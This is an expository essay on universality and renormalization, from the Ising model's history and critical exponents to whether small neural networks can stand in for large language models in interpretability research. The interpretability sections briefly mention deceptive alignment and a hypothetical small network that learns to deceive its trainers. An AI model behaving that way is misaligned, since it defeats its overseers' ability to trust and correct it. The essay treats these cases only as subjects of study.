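# Universality and renormalization as a justification for toy models, from the Ising model to neural networks

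## Background: toy models, phase transitions and the question of trust

The Ising model represents a magnet as a lattice of arrows, each pointing up or down, in which neighbouring arrows have a lower energy when they agree. It is not faithful to real materials. A real magnet's magnetism comes from electrons, which obey quantum mechanics, and a fluid's molecules move about freely instead of sitting on a lattice. But when a magnet nears the temperature at which it loses its magnetism, or a fluid nears the point at which its liquid and vapour become indistinguishable, certain quantities vanish or grow without limit as powers of their distance from that point. The powers that physicists calculate from the model match those measured in fluids and in some magnets. Quanta Magazine's *The Cartoon Picture of Magnets That Has Transformed Science* recounts that most physicists had accepted the model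 by 1965 but still wondered how such an unrealistic picture could get such specific numbers right.

The Ising model is a toy model, a deliberately simplified system that researchers study in place of a complicated one. Reutlinger, Hangleiter and Hartmann (2016), in *Understanding (With) Toy Models*, describe such models as strongly idealized representations of real phenomena that include only a few of the factors behind them. The boundary is vague because simplicity and idealization come in degrees, with climate simulations near the complex end. Researchers also call a toy model minimal if it keeps only what the behaviour in question needs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* adds that toy models usually predict poorly. The Ising model is unusual because its quantitative predictions are accurate in one narrow region.

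### The energy of a lattice of arrows

Physicists call each arrow a spin and write the energy of a whole arrangement as

E = −J Σ s_i s_j − h Σ s_i

Here s_i is the spin at site i, equal to +1 for up and −1 for down. The first sum runs over all pairs of neighbouring sites, counting each pair once, and the second runs over all sites. The coupling J is positive and sets how strongly neighbours influence each other. The external magnetic field has strength h and favours one direction over the other. A pair of aligned neighbours contributes −J to the energy, and a pair of opposed neighbours contributes +J. On a square lattice each spin has four neighbours, so with no field, reversing one spin inside an aligned patch raises the energy by 8J.

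Minimizing energy would line up every spin, but temperature works against this. In statistical mechanics, an arrangement with energy E occurs with probability proportional to exp(−E/T), where T is the temperature in the same units as J. For a spin whose four neighbours all point up, the odds of pointing down rather than up are therefore exp(−8J/T). That is about 1 to 3,000 when T equals J, and almost 1 to 2 when T equals 10J. The lattice therefore stays ordered at low temperature, while at high temperature each spin is almost equally likely to point up or down, whatever its neighbours do.

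The average of all the spins is the magnetization, m. It is 1 when every spin points up and 0 when up and down balance. The value that remains as the external field shrinks to zero is the spontaneous magnetization, and a permanent magnet stays magnetized because this value is not zero. The same model describes a fluid if "up" stands for a small cell of space that holds a molecule and "down" for an empty one. The difference in density between liquid and vapour then corresponds to the magnetization. Duminil-Copin (2022), in *100 Years of the (Critical) Ising Model on the Hypercubic Lattice*, traces the parallel back to Pierre Curie, who noticed in the 1890s that a magnet's response to temperature and field resembles a fluid's response to temperature and pressure.

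### The critical point and its exponents

On a square lattice the spontaneous magnetization is positive below a temperature of about 2.27J and zero above it. It falls to zero without a jump, so this is a continuous phase transition. The critical point is the set of parameter values at which such a transition happens, and its temperature is the critical temperature, Tc.

Away from Tc, distant spins are nearly independent, and the correlation between two spins decays exponentially with the distance between them. The correlation length is the distance over which this correlation drops by a fixed factor. According to Duminil-Copin, a piece of the lattice much smaller than the correlation length looks as it would at the critical point, while a much larger piece looks clearly hot or clearly cold. In two dimensions, the correlation length doubles each time the gap between the temperature and Tc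 halves. At Tc it is infinite, and the lattice contains patches of aligned spins of every size.

Close to the critical point the magnetization follows a power law,

m ∝ (Tc − T)^β, for T just below Tc,

and the power β is a critical exponent. (Physicists also write β for the inverse of the temperature, an unrelated quantity.) For the square lattice an exact formula exists, which Lars Onsager announced and Chen-Ning Yang proved:

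m = [1 − sinh(2J/T)^−4]^(1/8)

At Tc the hyperbolic sine equals 1 and the bracket vanishes. Just below Tc the bracket grows in proportion to Tc − T, so the outer power gives the magnetization an exponent of 1/8. The formula gives a magnetization m of 0.896 at ten per cent below Tc, 0.686 at one per cent below and 0.515 at a tenth of a per cent below. The first tenfold reduction in the distance from Tc multiplies m by 0.77 and the second by 0.75, very close to the limiting factor of 10^(−1/8). In mean-field theory, an older approximation in which every spin responds only to the average of all the others, the exponent is 1/2 and the limiting factor is 0.32. The exponent therefore measures how abruptly the order disappears, regardless of the value of Tc. Other quantities have their own exponents; for instance, the response of the magnetization to a weak field diverges with the power 7/4 in two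 dimensions.

### Universality

The critical temperature is about 2.27J on a square lattice, 3.64J on a triangular one and 1.52J on a hexagonal one, but the exponent is 1/8 on all three. Real materials show the same pattern. Duminil-Copin writes that iron loses its magnetism at about 770 degrees Celsius and certain alloys at little more than 100. Quantities that depend on such details, like the critical temperature, are called non-universal.

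Universality means that systems with different small-scale make-up share the same large-scale behaviour. Systems in the same universality class have the same critical exponents and the same scaling functions, which are the full curves that appear once the axes are suitably rescaled. Around 1971, Robert Griffiths and Leo Kadanoff hypothesized that three things determine the class: the number of dimensions, the symmetry of the spins, and how fast the coupling between spins weakens with distance. Changing any of them can change the large-scale behaviour. A one-dimensional chain of Ising spins, for example, has no spontaneous magnetization at any temperature above absolute zero. A magnet whose atomic moments can turn in every direction belongs to a different class from one whose moments lie along a single axis, because its symmetry is different. Ordinary fluids belong to the same class as the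 three-dimensional Ising model, because their density can deviate from its critical value in only two directions, up or down.

The explanation is renormalization, a method of repeatedly averaging over small distances, which makes most details of a model lose their influence. Liu (2024), in *How to do Renormalization*, writes that the theory justifies using toy models in place of microscopically accurate ones. Kadanoff, whom Duminil-Copin quotes, thought that for studying a qualitative feature "it often pays to look for the simplest possible example".

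Both statements are broader than the result behind them. The Ising model and a fluid agree only in their exponents and rescaled curves, and only close to a critical point. An engineer can't use universality to find the temperature at which a particular magnet will fail.

### Neural networks and the appeal of small ones

A neural network is a function with many adjustable parameters. In the simplest kind, each unit takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant and passes the result through a fixed nonlinear function. The units are arranged in layers, each feeding into the next. The number of units in a layer is its width, and the number of layers is the network's depth. Halverson (2026) gives a similarly simple account of training in *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence*, a physicist's introduction. A training loss adds up how far the network's outputs are from the desired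 ones over all examples, for instance as a sum of squared errors. Gradient descent repeatedly changes every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss. The starting parameters are random, so two training runs on the same data generally end with different parameters. In a language model, the inputs are pieces of text, and the loss in the main phase of training measures how badly the network predicts the next piece.

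Engineers therefore choose the architecture, the data and the loss, but not what the network learns from them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines interpretability as the effort to find out what a model has learned and why it behaves as it does, beyond recording its outputs. Alignment is the wider problem of making AI systems pursue what their designers and users intend. Interpretability is relevant to alignment when a model's behaviour is a poor guide to its aims. Barez and colleagues give the example of deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training while its actual aims differ. They argue that behavioural tests and training on human feedback do not reliably catch this failure.

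This is hard to study in large models, because nobody knows the right description of what goes on inside them and nobody can retrain one fifty times to see what varies. Small networks avoid both problems, since they can be retrained many times on a task simple enough that its correct solution is known in advance. A common choice is modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, on which 9 + 5 makes 2. Researchers can train a network on it with little computing power, trace its calculation through individual weights, and repeat the exercise from other random starts. Halverson adds a physicist's reason, which is that experiment is far ahead of theory in this field, so researchers should use toy models to get a rough understanding of mechanisms before they pursue theorems. These are good reasons to study small networks, but they give no reason to expect the findings to hold in large ones.

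### Two other things that go by the same name

Writers on neural networks use the word "universal" too, and in senses that are easy to confuse with the physical one.

The older use comes from the universal approximation theorem. Hornik, Stinchcombe and White (1989), in *Multilayer Feedforward Networks are Universal Approximators*, proved that a network with a single hidden layer (one layer between input and output) can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region to any desired accuracy if it has enough units. Intuitively, a unit with a very large weight acts as a step, close to 0 on one side of a threshold and close to 1 on the other. The difference between two shifted steps is a bump, and enough bumps of the right heights, side by side, can approximate any continuous curve. Hornik and colleagues left open how many units a given accuracy requires, and Halverson adds that even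 when good parameters exist, gradient descent may not find them.

This theorem does not support the use of toy models and, if anything, weakens the case for them. It shows that neural networks can represent almost anything, so knowing that two systems are both neural networks puts hardly any limit on how much they can differ.

The other use comes from interpretability, where Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) proposed in *Zoom In* that analogous features and circuits form across different models and tasks. They use "feature" to mean a direction in the space of a layer's activations (the outputs of its units) that responds to some property of the input, such as a curved edge. A circuit is a set of features and the weights that connect them. They had found curve detectors in four image-recognition networks of different design, but they called their evidence anecdotal. The name "feature universality"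 distinguishes this idea from the physical one.

Barez and colleagues now distinguish a weak form of the claim, that networks arrive at similar algorithms but may encode them differently, from a strong form, that their internal representations also converge. They judge that recurring patterns across many models support the weak form. They consider the strong form less well supported, because the similarity measures behind it have proved fragile. Even the weak form has exceptions. *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality* compared language models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters and found much the same circuit throughout one family of models but qualitatively different circuits in other families, although the models behaved alike on the task.

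In physics, universality means that systems such as water and a magnet share exponents even though their insides have almost nothing in common. Feature universality is the claim that the insides of different networks match. A researcher who takes apart a small network to learn how a large one works needs the insides to match, and universality of the physical kind does not guarantee that. This is why a dispute over modular addition drew so much attention. In 2023, Zhong and colleagues reported that networks trained on identical data had learned unrelated circuits. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) explains that if small models of one simple task have nothing in common, a large language model may contain many disjoint circuits for a single task, and finding them could be combinatorially hard. The paper argues, however, that the circuits Zhong and colleagues found are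 equivalent.

### What licenses the inference

We trust most simplified models on more ordinary grounds, because we can estimate the error from what they leave out. Reutlinger and colleagues give the example of calculating a planet's orbit from the sun and that planet alone. The calculation leaves out the other planets, but Newton's theory gives the strength of their pull, which is weak, so the error is small. Anyone who doubts this can add Jupiter to the calculation and compare the results.

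The Ising model cannot be defended this way. Statistical mechanics is very well confirmed, but it only derives the consequences of a given energy function. It does not make the energy of a lattice of arrows a close match for the energy of water. The model leaves out a lot, and restoring the missing details would shift the critical temperature a great deal. It still gets the critical exponents right because those details do not affect them.

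Some toy models have neither defence. In Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, agents of two colours on a grid move when fewer than about 30 per cent of their neighbours share their colour, and sharply divided neighbourhoods appear after a few rounds. These rules are not based on any well-confirmed theory of society. Reutlinger and colleagues conclude that such models sometimes show only how a phenomenon could possibly arise. That is still useful. For example, a small network that learned to deceive its trainers would prove that training can produce deception, but we could not infer from it how often this happens or whether it also happens in a model a million times larger.

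A simple model of a planet can be trusted because its error is known and small. A simple model of a magnet near its critical point can be trusted because the details it omits can be shown not to affect the result. A researcher who studies a small network in place of a large language model can rarely quantify the effect of what the small network leaves out. To extend a conclusion to the large model, the researcher must then either show that the omitted details do not affect the specific quantity being studied or test the conclusion directly on the large model.

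## How measurement made the Ising model credible

Until the early 1960s, most physicists dismissed the Ising model because it misrepresents how atoms interact. They came to trust it after comparing its predictions with precise measurements on fluids and finding surprisingly good agreement. Physicists could show only years later that the details the model omits do not matter.

Niss (2005), in *Phenomena, Models and Understanding*, divides the Ising model's first thirty years into three phases. Its inventors meant it as a realistic picture of a magnet. Quantum mechanics then discredited that picture, and from the late 1930s a few theorists revived the model as a simple example of phase transitions in general.

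### A chain of spins and a wrong step to three dimensions

In 1920 the German physicist Wilhelm Lenz wanted to explain Curie's law, which says that the magnetization a weak field induces in many solids is inversely proportional to temperature. Earlier theories derived the law by assuming that atomic magnets rotate freely, but a crystal would prevent this. Lenz proposed that they flip between two opposite positions and spend almost no time in between. In the notation of the previous section, a single spin then has an average value of tanh(h/T), which is close to h/T in a weak field, as Curie's law requires. Lenz also suggested, without doing a calculation, that ferromagnetism, the permanent magnetism of iron, would arise if an atom's energy depended on its neighbours. Duminil-Copin writes that Lenz did not mention ferromagnetism, but *History of the Lenz-Ising Model* (Brush, 1967) translates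 the passage in which he made this suggestion.

That task went to a student, Ernst Ising, who assumed that only neighbours interact and solved the model for a single line of spins. The magnetization of a long chain is

m = sinh(h/T) / √(sinh²(h/T) + exp(−4J/T))

As the field h shrinks to zero, the numerator vanishes, while the exponential stays positive at any temperature above absolute zero. The magnetization therefore vanishes too, and the chain is never a permanent magnet. This happens because reversing every spin to the right of some point breaks only one aligned pair, which raises the energy by 2J however many spins flip. A long chain has so many possible breaking points that heat always produces some breaks.

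Ising's 1925 paper wrongly extended this conclusion to three dimensions. As Niss explains, Ising considered a bundle of n parallel chains and made the coupling between chains so strong that all n spins in a cross-section always pointed the same way. Each cross-section then acts as one large spin, and the bundle behaves as a single chain with nh in place of h and nJ in place of J. The magnetization again vanishes with the field.

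This calculation leaves out what makes three dimensions different. Even so, the formula gives the opposite answer if the bundle becomes infinitely thick before the field is switched off. With h fixed, the exponential shrinks to zero as n grows, so m approaches 1 and stays there however weak the field becomes. The magnetization disappears with the field only if the bundle has finite thickness. Ising had been more careful in his thesis than in the paper, saying only that he expected the negative result to hold in three dimensions.

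Rudolf Peierls showed in 1936 that a flat sheet of spins does magnetize. An island of reversed spins in a sheet has a closed boundary, and every unit of its length costs an energy of 2J. A given boundary of length k therefore has a probability of at most exp(−2Jk/T). The number of possible boundaries around a given spin also grows with k, but no faster than k·4^k. At low temperature the probability falls faster than the number grows, so large islands are rare and most spins keep the same direction. In the version of the argument that Duminil-Copin gives, adding up these bounds proves that the sheet is magnetized below a temperature of about 0.74J. This is only a third of the true critical temperature, but it is enough to refute Ising's generalization. (Peierls's original proof contained an error, which later mathematicians repaired.)

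A model of a magnet thus has to get the number of dimensions right. Ising reduced it to make the calculation possible, and the model then failed to produce the phenomenon it was supposed to explain.

### Why physicists rejected the model

By the time Peierls corrected the mistake, physicists had another reason to reject the model. In 1928 Werner Heisenberg traced ferromagnetism to a quantum effect that arises from the electric repulsion between electrons and the rule that no two of them can occupy the same state. The resulting interaction involves all three components of each electron's spin, but the Ising model keeps only one. *The Survival of Ernst Ising and the Struggle to Solve His Model* (2022) credits Wolfgang Pauli with first writing the model's energy in its modern form, but he also objected in 1930 that quantum mechanics does not allow the other two components to be set to zero.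 John Van Vleck, a leading authority on magnetism, later called the model "a purely mathematical fiction".

Historians disagree about which objection did more to discredit the model. Brush points out that Heisenberg cited Ising's negative result as a reason for developing a more complicated theory. Niss thinks, with good evidence, that quantum mechanics was more important. Heisenberg and Pauli both suspected that a three-dimensional version would magnetize after all. Peierls proved that the model can be ferromagnetic but wrote in the same paper that it was now only of mathematical interest, so such a proof was evidently not enough to convince physicists that the model described real magnets.

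The Ising model's critics were right that it misdescribes the forces between atoms in iron, and no later discovery has changed that. But they were wrong to assume that a model with the wrong forces could not give correct numbers for anything.

### Onsager's solution

Interest in the Ising model revived because other problems turned out to have the same mathematics. In some alloys, for instance, atoms of two metals alternate in a regular pattern at low temperature and mix randomly at high temperature. Peierls showed that a theory of gas atoms sticking to a surface was equivalent to the Ising model. Physicists called such processes cooperative phenomena because each particle's behaviour depends on its neighbours.

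All theories of these transitions relied on approximations, and nobody knew whether the predicted behaviour came from the physics or from the approximation. Hendrik Kramers and Gregory Wannier chose the Ising model in 1941 because it was simple enough to test this. They found a symmetry that pairs every high temperature on the square lattice with a low one. If there is only one transition, it must lie at the temperature that is its own partner. This gave them a critical temperature of about 2.27J. They also proved that if the energy is continuous at that temperature, the specific heat (the energy needed to warm the system by one degree) cannot make the finite jump that mean-field theory predicts.

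Lars Onsager announced an exact solution of the Ising model on a square lattice without a magnetic field in February 1942 and published it in 1944. In his solution, the specific heat becomes infinite at the critical temperature, but only logarithmically, so every tenfold reduction in the distance from that temperature adds the same amount. The solution proved that statistical mechanics can produce a sharp transition, and that standard approximations fail near it. Onsager did not claim that it described a real material. He argued that exact methods were so scarce that it made sense to study solvable models "however far removed from natural crystals".

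Most physicists did not take the Ising model seriously. Yang, who published a proof of the magnetization formula in 1952, recalled colleagues speaking of "contracting the Ising disease". The main exception was Cyril Domb's group in London, which continued to calculate the model's critical behaviour. Specialists in alloys also took the model seriously, but their evidence was misleading. A 1955 review compared 1937 measurements on brass with the mean-field version and found reasonable agreement, since both showed a jump in the specific heat. Michael Buckingham and William Fairbank later explained that such agreement means little, because an experiment with poor temperature resolution smears out an infinite peak until it looks like a jump. A crude approximation does much the same, so a real test needed both better measurements and better calculations.

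### Fluids against the three-dimensional model

The first good evidence came from the density difference between a liquid and its vapour, which corresponds to the magnetization. Johannes van der Waals's classical theory of fluids gives it the mean-field exponent of 1/2. In 1945 the chemist Edward Guggenheim collected data on neon, argon, krypton, xenon, nitrogen, oxygen, carbon monoxide and methane, whose critical temperatures range from 44 to 290 kelvin. After Guggenheim divided each temperature and density by its critical value, the points fell close to a single curve. Physicists call this data collapse. The density difference followed

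ρ_liquid − ρ_gas ≈ 3.5 ρ_c (1 − T/Tc)^(1/3)

where ρ_c is the critical density. The exponent of 1/3 was clear evidence against van der Waals. The collapse itself was weaker evidence that details don't matter, because these are all small, simple molecules with similar forces between them.

Nobody could compare this result with the three-dimensional Ising model, which has no exact solution to this day. Domb's group used series expansions instead. At high temperature the coupling is a small correction, so one can write the response to a weak field as a power series in x = J/T and find each coefficient by counting patterns of bonds on the lattice. If the response diverges as (1 − x/x_c)^(−γ), the ratio of the nth coefficient to the one before it approaches

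(1/x_c) [1 + (γ − 1)/n]

Plotting the ratios against 1/n therefore gives the critical temperature from the intercept and the exponent γ from the slope. In 1961 George Baker added a method that replaces the series with a ratio of two polynomials and also works for the less regular low-temperature series. These calculations gave γ = 7/4 in two dimensions and about 5/4 in three. For the three-dimensional magnetization exponent β, Brush reports a range of 0.303 to 0.318.

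Michael Fisher, who worked with Domb, made the comparison in 1964. A group in Ottawa had carefully measured xenon, which was convenient because its atoms don't bond into molecules and its critical temperature is near room temperature. Fisher obtained β = 0.345 ± 0.015 from their data. He called how close this was to the model's value "remarkable, and perhaps unexpected", but thought the remaining gap of about 0.025 was probably real and attributed it to the model's confining molecules to a lattice. The xenon data were too irregular to determine γ and showed only that it exceeds 1.1, whereas van der Waals's theory gives 1.

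Alexander Voronel' and colleagues in Moscow measured the specific heat of argon, and later of oxygen, very close to the critical point and found that it kept rising where classical theory predicts a finite maximum. Fisher found that the series results for the Ising model followed the shape of the argon data above the critical temperature, Tc, even at temperatures within one part in 10,000 of it, although some measured points lay 5 to 10 per cent below the curve. Below Tc, the series results matched the slope of the data but not the size of the specific heat.

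The model's value for one exponent, δ, disagreed badly with measurement. At the critical temperature, the difference between a fluid's pressure and its critical value varies as the density's departure from its critical value raised to the power δ. Data on xenon, carbon dioxide and hydrogen gave δ ≈ 4.2, and the model gave 5.20 ± 0.15.

### Did Onsager's exponents match?

Quanta Magazine gives a different account, in which measurements of argon and helium showed that Onsager's solution had the right critical exponents, such as 1/8 and 7/4. This can't be correct, because those exponents belong to a two-dimensional lattice and the fluids were three-dimensional. When the temperature gets ten times closer to the critical temperature, the density difference between liquid and gas shrinks by only a quarter if the exponent is 1/8, but by more than half with the exponent that Fisher found for xenon.

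The account probably goes back to the specific heat. In 1961 Buckingham and Fairbank found that the specific heat of liquid helium rises logarithmically at the transition where it becomes a superfluid and flows without friction, and they remarked on the similarity to Onsager's result. The Moscow group also fitted a logarithm to argon. But physicists now assign helium's superfluid transition to a different universality class from the transition between liquid and vapour. Argon does belong with the three-dimensional Ising model, but that model's specific heat follows a power law with a small exponent, which is hard to tell from a logarithm over a limited range of temperatures. Wannier had warned in 1945 that the logarithm was probably peculiar to two dimensions.

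### Magnets, the original target

The model was less accurate for ferromagnets, the materials it was invented to describe. In most of them, the atomic moments can turn in any direction. Data on nickel gave γ = 1.35 ± 0.02, well above the Ising value and closer to the estimates for Heisenberg's model. The physicist George Benedek concluded in 1966 that the Ising model was inadequate for a real ferromagnet.

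The Ising model matched experiments better on crystals whose structure forces the moments to lie along one axis. One such crystal is manganese fluoride, MnF2, an antiferromagnet. Its neighbouring moments point in opposite directions, so its order is measured by the magnetization of every second site. In 1962 Peter Heller and Benedek determined this magnetization from the frequency at which the fluorine nuclei absorb radio waves, which is proportional to it. They found an exponent of 0.335 ± 0.01, almost the same as Guggenheim's for fluids. In 1964 Domb and the Dutch physicist Andries Miedema reported fair agreement for a family of cobalt salts whose magnetic behaviour near one kelvin also depends on direction.

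### Agreement came before explanation

Niss argues that the results on fluids changed physicists' minds. Brush instead emphasizes Baker's method, but reliable series results existed before it, and almost nobody had compared them with experiments. Yang later proposed two other causes, the idea of universality and the discovery of mathematical relations between exponents. Niss replies that nobody in the mid-1960s defended the model by appealing to universality, a hypothesis that took its general form only around 1970. The relations between exponents could not have supported the model either, since theorists were using the model to test them.

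No one had come to see the model as more realistic, either. In lectures in 1964, Fisher still ranked it below Heisenberg's model for magnets and below models of freely moving molecules for gases. But he concluded from the agreement that only "the grosser features of the model" matter near the critical point, especially the number of dimensions and the short range of the forces. He inferred this from data, and the theory of Leo Kadanoff and Kenneth Wilson later explained why.

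The evidence of 1964 was rough. The best current value of β is 0.326, which lies between Fisher's estimate for xenon and the range calculated for the model, and outside the stated error of both. The current value of δ, 4.79, also lies between the measurement and the calculation. The gap in β therefore came from errors in the data and the series, and Fisher was wrong to attribute it to the artificial lattice. Robert Hocken and Michael Moldover confirmed this in 1976, when they measured xenon, carbon dioxide and sulphur hexafluoride much closer to their critical points and found β to be about 0.32 to 0.33. The early agreement was persuasive because the main alternative, a β of 1/2, was much further off.

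### The best current values

Six exponents describe the usual measurements. The comparisons above used β, γ and δ, and the other three are α, ν and η. As the temperature T approaches Tc, the specific heat grows as 1/|T − Tc|^α and the correlation length as 1/|T − Tc|^ν. At Tc, the correlation between spins a distance r apart falls as 1/r^(d−2+η) in d dimensions.

The most precise values of the critical exponents come from the conformal bootstrap, which starts from consistency conditions instead of a lattice. It assumes that the system at its critical point looks the same under transformations that preserve angles, including any change of scale. Theorists can calculate the correlation between four points by pairing the points in different ways, and the results must agree. Each calculation is a sum of terms with weights that cannot be negative. For a proposed set of exponents, a computer searches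 for a combination of these conditions that would require a sum of non-negative terms to be negative. If it finds one, no theory can have those exponents. Repeating the search with other exponents rules out all but a tiny island of values.

*Bootstrapping the 3d Ising Stress Tensor* (Chang, Dommes and colleagues, 2024) added correlations that involve the flow of energy and momentum, which made the island 40 to 50 times smaller. The resulting values are η = 0.036297612 ± 0.000000048 and ν = 0.62997097 ± 0.00000012. The best lattice simulation it cites gives 0.036284 ± 0.00004 and 0.62998 ± 0.00005. The other four exponents in the table follow from η and ν through standard relations, such as α = 2 − 3ν and γ = ν(2 − η).

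| Exponent | Mean-field | 2D Ising (exact) | 3D Ising, simulation | 3D Ising, bootstrap | Fluids, measured | Single-axis magnets, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α (specific heat) | 0 (jump) | 0 (logarithm) | 0.1101 | 0.110087 | 0.11 ± 0.03 (sulphur hexafluoride) | – |
| β (magnetization or density difference) | 1/2 | 1/8 | 0.32642 | 0.326419 | 0.32 to 0.33 | 0.335 ± 0.01 (MnF2) |
| γ (response to a weak field) | 1 | 7/4 | 1.2371 | 1.237075 | above 1.1 (xenon, 1964) | 1.25 ± 0.02 (FeF2) |
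| δ (magnetization and field at Tc) | 3 | 15 | 4.790 | 4.789843 | about 4.2 (1955) | – |
| ν (correlation length) | 1/2 | 1 | 0.62998 | 0.629971 | – | 0.64 ± 0.01 (FeF2) |
| η (correlations at Tc) | 0 | 1/4 | 0.03628 | 0.036298 | – | – |

The measured α comes from a 1993 experiment on the Space Shuttle, done there because on the ground a fluid near its critical point is so compressible that its own weight makes it denser at the bottom. David Belanger and Hideki Yoshizawa measured the values for iron fluoride, FeF2, by neutron scattering in 1987. Theory is now far more precise than experiment, so the measurements can confirm only the first two digits of the theoretical values.

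The bootstrap values also depend on assumptions. Reehorst (2026), in *Region bounds, error margins and certified positivity in the numerical conformal bootstrap*, lists four gaps between published bounds and a mathematical theorem. For example, the computer rules out individual points, not whole regions, and it works with rounded numbers. Reehorst closed all four gaps and proved that ν lies between 0.565 and 0.690 for every theory that meets certain conditions. This range excludes the mean-field value of 1/2. The proven range for η, 0.011 to 0.080, is hardly narrower than the assumed range of 0.010 to 0.081.

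Even this theorem is not about a lattice of spins. Reehorst notes that the angle-preserving symmetry of the three-dimensional Ising model is still a conjecture, and that physicists rely on universality to identify the model with a single theory on the island. The close agreement with simulations is therefore important evidence that the bootstrap describes the right system.

### Directed percolation, confirmed after fifty years

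The Ising model describes systems in thermal equilibrium. Directed percolation, which grew out of work by Simon Broadbent and John Hammersley in 1957, is a minimal model of a process that is not in equilibrium, such as an epidemic. Every site on a lattice is either active or inactive. At each step, an active site activates each of its neighbours with probability p, and an inactive site can never become active by itself. Below a critical value of p, all activity eventually dies out for good. Above it, activity can persist, and the share of active sites grows as a power β of the distance from the critical value. In simulations, β is about 0.58 on a surface and 0.28 on a line.

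In the early 1980s Hans-Karl Janssen and Peter Grassberger conjectured that many different systems with such a point of no return share these exponents. Clear experimental evidence came in 2007, when Kazumasa Takeuchi and colleagues applied an alternating voltage to a thin layer of liquid crystal, which made it turbulent. The turbulence has two forms, one of them full of line-shaped defects. Patches of the defect-rich form can spread or die out, but they almost never appear on their own, so they behave like active sites, with the voltage in the role of p. The area they covered grew with an exponent of 0.59 ± 0.04. By 2009 the group had measured twelve exponents, and all of them agreed with directed percolation in two dimensions.

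For the Ising model, measurements had suggested universality before there was a theory of it. In this case, theorists had conjectured the universality class and calculated its exponents long before the experiment, so the group could not adjust them to fit the data. The number of dimensions was again essential, because the exponent for a line would have been wrong by a factor of two.

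## The renormalization argument, step by step

Fisher inferred from measurements that only the coarse features of the Ising model matter near its critical point. The renormalization group explains why. A physicist replaces a system with a coarser version of itself, shrinks it back to the original scale, and repeats this many times while tracking how the system's parameters change. If two systems that differ in most details end up with the same parameters, they agree in every quantity that the coarse-graining preserves.

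### Adding up random numbers

The central limit theorem states that the sum of many independent random numbers has a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution, almost regardless of the distribution of the individual numbers. Liu treats it as a case of renormalization. Take a random variable X with mean 0, add two independent copies of it, and divide by √2:

X' = (X₁ + X₂)/√2

The addition is the coarse-graining step, because it replaces two numbers with their sum and loses the individual values. The division then rescales the sum to keep the spread constant. Ten repetitions combine 2^10 = 1,024 copies of the original variable.

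Cumulants are numbers that describe the shape of a distribution. The first is the mean, the second is the variance, the third measures how lopsided the distribution is, and the fourth measures how heavy its tails are. For a Gaussian, all cumulants from the third onwards are zero. When independent variables add, so do their cumulants, and dividing a variable by √2 divides its nth cumulant by 2^(n/2). One step therefore turns the nth cumulant, κ_n, into

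κ_n' = 2 · 2^(−n/2) κ_n = 2^(1 − n/2) κ_n

The factor is 1.41 for the mean, 1 for the variance, 0.71 for the third cumulant and 0.5 for the fourth, and it keeps falling after that.

The waiting time until a radioactive atom decays has an exponential distribution, which is very lopsided. If we subtract its mean and scale its variance to 1, its third cumulant (the skewness) is 2 and its fourth is 6. Ten doublings reduce the skewness to 2/32, or about 0.06, and the fourth cumulant to about 0.006. A coin toss that pays +1 or −1 also has mean 0 and variance 1, but its skewness is 0 and its fourth cumulant is −2. Ten doublings leave the skewness at 0 and shrink the fourth cumulant to about −0.002. The two sums then have almost the same distribution, even though a single waiting time and a single coin toss have very different ones.

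The Gaussian with mean 0 is a fixed point, because the step leaves it unchanged. Physicists call a small departure from a fixed point relevant if it grows under repeated steps, irrelevant if it shrinks and marginal if it stays constant. Here the mean is relevant, since a mean of 0.01 becomes 0.32 after ten doublings. The variance is marginal and all the higher cumulants are irrelevant, which is why the mean and variance are enough to describe a large sum.

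The theorem requires finite variance. The Cauchy distribution has such heavy tails that the average of two independent copies has the same distribution as a single copy. It is therefore a fixed point of a different rescaling, which divides the sum by 2 instead of √2, and sums of Cauchy variables never approach a Gaussian. The starting points that lead to a given fixed point form its basin of attraction.

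Spins near a critical point violate another condition, independence. On a square lattice at the critical temperature, the correlation between two spins falls only as the distance to the power −1/4. The sum over an L by L block of spins then has a typical size proportional to L^(15/8), whereas independent spins would give L. The review *The Ising model* (2025) describes the task as finding non-standard limit theorems for dependent variables. Physicists approach it by tracking how the couplings between spins change from one scale to the next.

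### A chain of spins

For a chain of Ising spins this calculation is exact. Let K = J/T, the coupling divided by the temperature, so that a large K means a cold chain. Each neighbouring pair contributes a factor exp(K s s') to the probability of an arrangement. To coarse-grain the chain, add up the probabilities over both values of every second spin. A spin between neighbours s₁ and s₃ contributes

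exp(K(s₁ + s₃)) + exp(−K(s₁ + s₃))

which equals 2 cosh 2K if s₁ and s₃ agree and 2 if they differ. A direct coupling K' between s₁ and s₃ would favour agreement by the factor exp(2K'). The remaining spins therefore form a new Ising chain with exp(2K') = cosh 2K, which is the same as

tanh K' = (tanh K)²

The correlation between any two surviving spins stays the same, although the number of sites between them has halved.

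Suppose the chain starts at K = 2. Successive steps reduce K to 1.65, 1.31, 0.96, 0.63, 0.32, 0.10 and 0.01. After seven steps, spins 128 sites apart in the original chain are practically independent. Starting at a lower temperature only delays the loss of order. When K is large, each step subtracts about 0.35 from it, so a chain with K = 10 looks ordered for about 29 steps, or about 500 million sites, before losing its order in the same way.

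The formula also shows why the chain has no transition above zero temperature. At a critical point the correlation length is infinite. Each step halves the correlation length in units of the current spacing, so an infinite length stays infinite. A critical chain could therefore never flow to K = 0, where the spins are independent, and would need a fixed point at some other finite coupling. But tanh K equals its own square only when it is 0 or 1, so the only other fixed point is at infinite K, which corresponds to zero temperature.

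### The square lattice

The same trick is harder to use on a square lattice because it creates new kinds of coupling. Suppose we remove every second spin in a checkerboard pattern. Each removed spin had four neighbours, and summing over it couples all four to one another. At the true critical coupling of K = 0.441, Liu's exact formulas give three couplings in place of the original one: 0.275 between nearest neighbours on the new lattice, 0.137 between diagonal neighbours, and −0.036 for a term involving four spins at once. The next step adds couplings between more distant spins and larger groups, and the list soon becomes infinite.

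Alexander Migdal and Kadanoff found a crude way around this. Keep only the spins that lie in both an even row and an even column, which is one in four. Along a kept row, two bonds and one unwanted spin separate each pair of kept spins. Now move the bonds of every discarded row onto the kept row beside it, so that each bond there has strength 2K, and do the same with the columns. The spins at the crossings of discarded rows and columns have no bonds left and drop out. Every other unwanted spin has only two neighbours, so the chain formula applies with 2K in place of K:

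K' = ½ ln cosh 4K

Moving bonds changes the energy of most arrangements, so this is only an approximation. The table compares it with the exact result for the chain.

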